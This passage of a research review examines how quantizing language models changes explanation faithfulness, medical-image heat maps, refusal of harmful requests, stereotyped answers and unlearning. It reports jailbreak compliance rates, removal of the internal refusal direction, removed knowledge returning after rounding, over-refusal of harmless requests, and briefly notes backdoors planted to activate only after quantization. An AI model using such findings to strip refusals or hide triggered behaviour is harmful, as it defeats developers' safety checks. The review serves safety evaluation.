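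The pass rate fell by only 1.5 percent on average, but a model can pass more often by making larger edits, which reveal less about what drove its original answer. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, Qwen2.5-7B's pass rate on this kind of task rose from 64.8 to 67.4 percent, but its edits also grew from 0.37 to 0.57 of the text's length.

The biasing-features test for written explanations adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation counts as unfaithful. The other test, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. Its score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means mostly the same words mattered for both.

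The two tests can disagree sharply, as Qwen2.5-14B's results on the sentence-pair task show.

| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Accuracy | Faithful in the hint test | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 69.5% | 90.0% | 0.819 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 67.9% | 92.0% | 0.820 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 70.0% | 93.0% | 0.845 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 78.5% | 41.8% | 0.895 |

The 4-bit GPTQ build looks like the best of the four by accuracy and CC-SHAP, but it failed the hint test more than half the time and did similarly badly on two other datasets. It probably followed hints more often than the original model, which is a change in its answers as well as its explanations. It might also have changed its answers erratically, which the test would count the same way. A 4-bit GPTQ build of this model also failed unexpectedly on individual facts in the earlier factual recall study.

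Across all models and datasets, quantization lowered faithfulness in the hint test by an average of 3.4 percentage points, but by only about 1.6 points when this build's three results are excluded. Most quantized models' explanations are about as faithful as those of the original models, so the average is a poor predictor of the risk from a particular build.

The choice of model often mattered more than its precision. Llama 3 8B passed the hint test on 52.6 percent of sentence pairs at full precision, while the 4-bit versions of the 70-billion-weight model passed on 83 to 89 percent. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a larger quantized model over a smaller full-precision one when faithfulness is critical.

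### Ratings by people and by language models

Forty-eight people rated explanations from three of the Qwen models on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper reports that trust and coherence fell by up to 8.5 percent, but its table of ratings implies a larger drop. Averaged over the three models, trust in written explanations fell from 3.42 at full precision to 3.05 in the quantized versions, and trust in counterfactuals fell from 3.90 to 3.16. Each person rated 15 explanations, giving only about 30 ratings for each model version and explanation type, so the differences between individual versions are uncertain.

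Wang and colleagues then had three language models rate the same explanations, as a cheap substitute for human raters. The models missed much of the decline. DeepSeek-R1 gave Qwen2.5-72B's written explanations nearly full marks for trust at every precision, with averages of 5.00 for the full-precision version and 5.00, 5.00 and 4.93 for the quantized ones. Human raters gave averages of 3.38 for the full-precision version and 3.21, 2.97 and 2.92 for the quantized ones.

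None of the judges' scores correlated significantly with the human ratings. However, each correlation was based on only 12 model versions, so it had to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, and the highest was 0.507. The judges may do better than chance on written explanations, but these data don't justify relying on them alone.

### Medical images on small devices

Studies of quantized medical classifiers often don't compare the model's heat maps with those of a full-precision version, a comparison that a clinic would need. In *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices*, Lavaei, Beigzad and colleagues (2025) describe the heat maps of their quantized endoscopy classifier as robust, but their evidence is a set of pictures from the quantized network alone.

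Grad-CAM is also hard to use on small devices because it needs gradients, which the integer programs that run 8-bit networks usually don't provide. A developer may therefore compute the heat map on a different version of the network from the one that made the decision. LIME avoids this problem because it needs only outputs, but it has to run the network many times for each image.

Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, builds the explanation into the network. The classifier divides an image into 196 patches, computes the evidence for each class in every patch, and averages it to get the class scores. The patch evidence also serves as the explanation map, so the map and the decision come from the same calculation. Angelakis converted 210 trained networks into 8-bit files and ran them. Of 964,920 predictions, 240 changed, and the most important tenth of patches in the original and 8-bit networks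 overlapped by 96.9 percent on average.

The study compared the converted networks with the same networks under simulated rounding, so it shows that conversion to a working file preserved the maps, but not that they match those of a network trained at full precision. The image sets don't mark where the disease is, so the study also can't show whether the maps point to it.

When Angelakis replaced all the learned weights with random ones, the new maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, but the overlap of the top tenth of patches fell to 0.109, about chance level. Anyone who publishes a quantized medical classifier should therefore report the overlap of the most important regions as well as overall similarity.

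Before comparing heat maps, a clinic needs to know whether quantization changed the diagnoses. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (Kotla and Gomez, 2026) compared four mammography classifiers at 32 and 8 bits. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.0 to 66.5 percent. Wide ResNet-50 lost only one point of accuracy, but its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 65.1 to 51.5.

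Kotla and Gomez compared the probabilities that the full-precision and 8-bit versions gave for each image, which doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis. They flagged an image if the cosine similarity was below 0.8. The 8-bit ResNet-50 was right on 30.1 percent of flagged images and 70.8 percent of the rest, while the full-precision version was right on about 70 percent of the flagged ones. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, one would expect these figures if the versions disagreed on nearly all flagged images. Counting changed diagnoses would probably work almost as well.

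Before installing the 8-bit version, a clinic could run it and the full-precision original on its own unlabelled images, if it can borrow a computer that runs the original. A radiologist could then read the images on which the two versions disagree. Where they agree, the clinic could compare their heat maps for the shared diagnosis. If the heat-map method has a random step, the clinic could also repeat it on the original to see how much the maps differ by chance.

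## Safety behaviour and the need to test the released build

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and avoid stereotypes, but they often test this behaviour only at full precision. The Ferrara article mentioned earlier reported that compressed models can pass multiple-choice bias tests and still give biased answers to open-ended questions. Its measurements come from a separate paper, *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026).

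Other studies have found that quantization can lower the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, raise it or leave it about the same. Quantization can also bring back information that a developer had removed. Measurements of the model's internals have not reliably shown which builds are affected.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Ferrara's main tests used Qwen3.6-27B with 320 open-ended requests in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. In one example, a landlord asks for advice about tenants who are behind on rent, some students and some middle-aged. The landlord doesn't ask for a generalisation about either group, so a model that makes one has introduced a stereotype unprompted. The main judge was Qwen3-8B, from the same model family as the tested model, so Ferrara also had an independent model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5, score the answers.

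| Test | 16-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 33.2% | 33.0% | 33.4% | 34.0% |
| Unbiased multiple-choice answers | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Open-ended answers with stereotypes, judged by Claude Sonnet-5 | (not tested) | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Open-ended answers with stereotypes, judged by Qwen3-8B | (not tested) | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

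Ferrara did not run the open-ended test at 16 bits, so the results can't show that quantization caused the stereotypes. The original model might produce just as many. The data therefore don't fully support the article's statement that a compressed model can reach users "measurably more biased."

The results also don't establish a clear rise with compression. The rate was roughly flat with Claude Sonnet-5 as the judge. It nearly doubled with Qwen3-8B as the judge, but Qwen3-8B's verdicts on a sample of 160 answers didn't correlate with those of two independent judges. Ferrara calls the rise provisional.

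Five smaller models, from the Llama, Gemma, Phi, Granite and OLMo families, gave stereotyped answers 20 to 30 percent of the time. Their 8-bit and 2-bit builds showed no clear difference, but each result came from only 60 answers. Since 8-bit quantization usually changes little, many of the stereotypes were probably present at full precision.

Another benchmark, which shares no questions with the first, gives better evidence of a rise in bias. An independent judge found biased text in 13.5 percent of Qwen3.6-27B's answers at 4 bits and 23.0 percent at 2 bits, with about 960 answers at each precision. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so strong compression may increase bias on some kinds of prompt.

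Ferrara explains the contrast between refusals and open-ended answers by how close each decision is. Suppose the model prefers an unbiased continuation by a margin $m$, and rounding shifts that margin by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that the preference reverses is

$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, a margin of 6 almost never reverses, while a margin of 1 reverses 16 percent of the time. If lower precision doubles $\sigma$, the figures become 0.1 and 31 percent. Safety training may give refusals wide margins and leave narrow ones in open-ended answers, which it rarely targets directly. But the formula also predicts more stereotypes at lower precision, and Claude Sonnet-5 found no clear increase on the main test.

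### Labels and actual bits per weight

Ferrara also claims that models are compressed 3 to 14 times as much as their precision labels indicate, but the article's own measurements contradict this. The weights are 3 to 14 times smaller than at 16 bits, while the labels are wrong by only 11 to 40 percent, and they overstate the compression.

| Build | Bits on the label | Measured bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits |
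|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 4-bit | 4 | 5.235 | 3.1 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 2-bit | 2 | 2.789 | 5.7 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 1-bit | 1 | 1.128 | 14.2 times |
| Gemma-4-31B, 4-bit | 4 | 4.901 | 3.3 times |
| Gemma-4-31B, 2-bit | 2 | 2.220 | 7.2 times |

The 2-bit Qwen build averages more than 2 bits per weight because quantizers keep the sensitive parts at higher precision. Its feed-forward weights average 2.14 bits, its attention weights 3.55 and its output matrix 4.53. At exactly 2 bits, 27 billion weights would take 6.75 GB, but at the measured average they take about 9.4 GB.

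A safety comparison between two "2-bit" models can be unfair because their actual average bits per weight may differ. The Qwen build has about a quarter more bits per weight than the Gemma build. A user can estimate a build's average by multiplying the file size in bytes by eight and dividing by the number of weights.

### Refusals at lower precision

The largest comparison of methods is *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), which introduced a set of 1,067 safety questions called OpenMiniSafety. The paper tested 66 quantized versions of four models, made with four post-training methods and two kinds of quantization-aware training. Post-training quantization and quantization-aware training could both reduce safety, and no method did best across all models, bit widths and tests.

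The study found that training-based methods such as QLoRA were less safe than post-training ones. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports the opposite, with every method reducing safety but post-training ones reducing it more. The training data may explain the disagreement, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without quantization. *Q-resafe* also proposes a safety patch that brings a quantized model's behaviour back toward the original's.

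*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that quantization consistently reduced safety in tests in English, Korean and Arabic.

Some builds lose most of their refusals without an obvious drop in writing quality. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten of these versions, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while a text-quality score improved or fell by no more than about 2 points. The table shows some of these builds.

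| Model and method | Change in text-quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |

The measured size of these losses depends on how refusals are scored. When a language model judged them, the largest change in any build was still 57 points.

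Seven of the ten were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. By contrast, Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for llama.cpp, changed the judged refusal rate by less than 3 points in all six models. Bit width alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will keep refusing.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found mixed results even within one model, Qwen3-4B, using 300 requests from each of several tests.

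| Version of Qwen3-4B | Complied with unsafe requests | Complied with requests to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.67% | 42.67% |
| 8-bit | 13.33% | 47.00% |
| AWQ | 11.00% | 45.33% |
| Simple 4-bit | 19.00% | 53.67% |

If two versions disagree on 10 percent of 300 requests, a paired test can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. The increases and decreases in compliance with unsafe requests could therefore be noise. The 11-point rise on deception is more convincing, because it would be detectable unless the versions disagreed on nearly half of the requests.

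In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57 to 78 percent with the simple 4-bit method. But 42 percent of that build's answers were incoherent, and its score on a programming test fell from 41 to 9 percent. It would have failed an ordinary quality check, so it is less dangerous than a build that answers coherently but no longer refuses unsafe requests.

### Opposite changes in two small models

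*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) covers three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. It found that 4-bit rounding made one model more compliant with harmful requests and another less.

In one test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 18.0 percent of requests at 16 bits and 24.2 percent at 4 bits. Based on human labels for a sample of the replies, the estimated rise was larger, at 19.4 points, but with a wide margin of error. Most replies hit a length limit, and the human labellers counted more of these unfinished answers as harmful.

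The other test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of them at 16 bits and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. Its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not simply become safer. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether other changes of the same size to the weights would have the same effect. Quantization turns the original weights $W$ into $W + E$, where $E$ is the rounding error. One version reversed the error, giving $W - E$. For example, a weight of 0.33 that rounds to 0.30 has an error of −0.03, so it becomes 0.36 in this version. Other versions shuffled the errors among nearby weights or replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. The table shows how much each version changed compliance,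 in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already started | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed rounding errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M, 4-bit | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The random errors had little effect on average, so neither model consistently becomes more or less compliant when its weights change. The direction of the change depended on the pattern of rounding. Individual random versions of Llama ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, which suggests that two builds of the same model can easily shift in opposite directions.

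Measuring perplexity would not have revealed this. When quantization errors were half their normal size, Llama was already 5.8 points less compliant, but its perplexity on harmless replies had risen by only about 0.5 percent. The 4-bit format that raised perplexity most in all three models did not make Qwen2.5-3B more compliant.

In Kaya's 8-bit builds, the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of harmful requests, but the changes went in both directions, so the overall rates stayed about the same. Testing only a few prompts can therefore mislead. If the quantized model answers one request that the original refused, that is weak evidence that it has become less safe overall. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, and otherwise comparing each 4-bit build with its original.

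### The internal refusal direction

Refusal is one of the few safety behaviours with a fairly simple internal explanation. In many chat models it depends on a single direction in the residual stream. Researchers compute this direction as they would a steering vector, by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

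*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) examined the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B and found that it still controlled refusal after compression. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was at least 0.99 after quantization with LLM.int8() and AWQ, but ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 in pruned models.

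Chhabra and Khalili argue that this explains why quantized models tend to be safer than pruned ones. Their evidence is incomplete because they measured attack success only in the original and pruned models and relied on earlier studies for the safety of quantized models.

Kadadekar's results show that a quantized model can keep nearly the same refusal direction and still refuse far less often. The direction's cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build tested, including those whose refusal rate fell by more than 60 points. Suppose the average activation is (5, 0) on harmful requests and (0, 0) on harmless ones, and the model refuses when the first number exceeds 3. If quantization moves the harmful average to (2, 0), the cosine similarity is still 1, but the model now complies with a typical harmful request.

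Kaya instead measured how far each activation lies along the direction. 4-bit rounding shifted the activations as expected in both models, but it also shifted them in tests where the models' behaviour did not change. In Qwen2.5-3B, the shift was larger on jailbreak prompts, where compliance barely changed, than in the test where compliance rose. Neither measurement can yet replace a refusal test.

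Kadadekar also looked at the neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests. Quantization error was 39 percent larger in these neurons than in others, but the same was true in builds that kept refusing. Comparing the wording of refusals before and after quantization worked better. A score based on changes in their variety and length flagged all ten dangerous builds and cleared about half of the 45. However, Kadadekar tuned the score on these same builds, and computing it requires running harmful requests through both the original and quantized models, which is most of the work of testing refusals directly.

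### Repairing refusal in pruned models

Chhabra and Khalili also tried to repair refusal by changing the weights of one layer. If $W$ is a weight matrix that writes to the residual stream and $r$ is the original model's refusal direction, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W$$

This amplifies the part of the layer's output along $r$. If $r$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.02, that part grows by 2 percent and the rest stays the same.

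The repair reduced attack success by up to 41 percent in relative terms, with almost no effect on general benchmarks. In Llama-2-7B after one kind of pruning, a 41 percent reduction would bring the success rate of plain harmful requests from 17 to about 10 percent. The repair did not reduce the success of some attacks, and one became slightly more successful. A few of the percentages mean little. In one pruned version of Llama-3-8B, only 1 of 100 plain harmful requests succeeded before the repair, so the reported 18.4 percent reduction amounts to less than one request.

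All of these tests used pruned models. The repair restores a direction that pruning shifts but quantization barely changes, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit in a quantized model that refuses less.

### Removed knowledge that returns after rounding

Developers sometimes need to remove information from a trained model, such as private data or copyrighted text. Retraining the model without it is expensive, so they often use unlearning, which fine-tunes the model until it no longer reproduces the information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) found that rounding the model's weights to 4 bits can restore much of the removed information.

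Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.33 to 0.31. With the 4-bit step of 0.1 from the earlier rounding example, both values round to 0.3 and the edit disappears. At 8 bits the step is about 0.0055, so the values become roughly 0.331 and 0.309 and the edit remains nearly unchanged.

Unlearning edits are usually small because larger ones would damage the model's other abilities. Common unlearning tests use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in the training of Llama 3 8B. Some small edits survive rounding. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a change from 0.36 to 0.34 moves the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.3, but only about one in five edits of 0.02 crosses such a boundary.

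Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. After unlearning with methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference. In tests on the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much of the knowledge as simple rounding did.

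In one case, unlearning cut the model's score for continuing passages from the novels from 99.8 to 13.0, but quantizing it to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6. A model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3. Anyone who tested only the full-precision version would have concluded that unlearning had worked almost perfectly.

### A remedy and its costs

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, makes larger edits that are more likely to survive rounding. To limit side effects, it changes only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten. The table compares 4-bit models with and without SURE. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, while NPO treats that text as an example of a bad answer.

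| 4-bit model | Continues passages from the novels | Answers questions about the novels | Answers questions it should still know |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Never trained on the novels | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| Gradient ascent with SURE | 16.4 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
| NPO | 70.9 | 34.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO with SURE | 16.1 | 36.9 | 34.9 |

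SURE nearly eliminated the copied passages, but the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell by about 15 points. With NPO, the model also answered questions about the novels as well as if no unlearning had taken place, so SURE had removed the books' wording but not the model's knowledge of them. In another combination of methods, SURE reduced the score on general trivia to zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the settings.

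Later papers report better results. Barros (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freezes the original weights and concentrates the edits in small added matrices. In one test on the novels, this raised the 4-bit model's score on knowledge it should keep from 50.2 to 58.1. *KUDA* (2026) found that removed knowledge did not consistently return at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit models lost some general ability.

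After unlearning with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a model's score for knowledge of the news articles rose by 9.4 points when it was quantized to 4 bits. The resulting score of 28.8 was still below the 35.4 of a model that had never seen the articles. Unlearning can therefore succeed even if some knowledge returns, and the score of a model that never saw the material is a better standard than zero.

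*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) explains the failures somewhat differently. Unlearning can leave the model in a state where very small changes to the weights in certain directions restore the knowledge, and rounding makes such changes. The paper proposes a method that seeks a state in which forgetting is less sensitive to them. With any of these methods, the developer still needs to test the quantized model, because success at full precision doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

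These changes are accidental, but Egashira and colleagues (2024) showed that someone can also deliberately plant harmful behaviour that appears only after quantization.

### Which version an evaluation covers

A safety evaluation or an analysis of a model's internals applies directly only to the build tested. The evidence for this is strongest at 4 bits, where AWQ, Q4_K_M and simple rounding affected the same two models differently in Kaya's tests. At 8 bits, most results stay close to the original model's, so an evaluation of the full-precision model is better evidence about the quantized build than it is at 4 bits, though still indirect. Linear probe results often carry over to a quantized copy, but they can't establish how that copy will respond to a harmful request.

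Even the same file can behave differently when its settings change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) left the weights of Qwen2.5-72B at 16 bits and quantized only the key-value cache. No refusals changed to compliance at 8 bits, but 5.3 percent did at 4 bits and 89.5 percent did at 2 bits. These percentages fit a set of only 19 requests, with one change at 4 bits and 17 at 2 bits, so the 4-bit result is uncertain, although the collapse at 2 bits is clear.

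An evaluation report should identify the exact file, the quantization method, and the software and cache precision used to run the model. Ferrara proposes that regulators require evaluations to name the deployed configuration and include open-ended questions in several languages. Naming the configuration would take little effort. Open-ended questions are useful even though the effect of compression on stereotypes is uncertain, because multiple-choice tests did not detect stereotypes at any precision.

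### Compressed versions under EU and California rules

The European Union's AI Act sets obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's guidelines on which models and companies these obligations cover use training computation as one criterion. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), if a model was trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations, the total for a quantized version must include the original's training computation as well as the small amount needed for quantization. A company therefore can't avoid these obligations simply by quantizing its model.

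According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the original provider's later work on a model is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new one. A 4-bit copy released by the original provider would presumably count as the same model, even if it refuses fewer harmful requests than the original.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that other companies that modify a model become providers only if they use more than a third of its original training computation. Quantization uses far less. For a model trained with $10^{23}$ operations, a third is about $3 \times 10^{22}$. GPTQ's four-hour run on a model with 175 billion weights would need about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations on a processor that performs $3 \times 10^{14}$ per second. A volunteer or company that publishes 4-bit copies of somebody else's model will therefore almost never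 become a provider under this rule.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Whether a quantized build counts as substantially modified is debatable. Rounding changes nearly every weight, but a developer could reasonably call an 8-bit copy with almost the same behaviour a minor modification. That would be harder to justify for a build that no longer refuses most of the requests the original refused, and the developer has to test the build to know which case applies.
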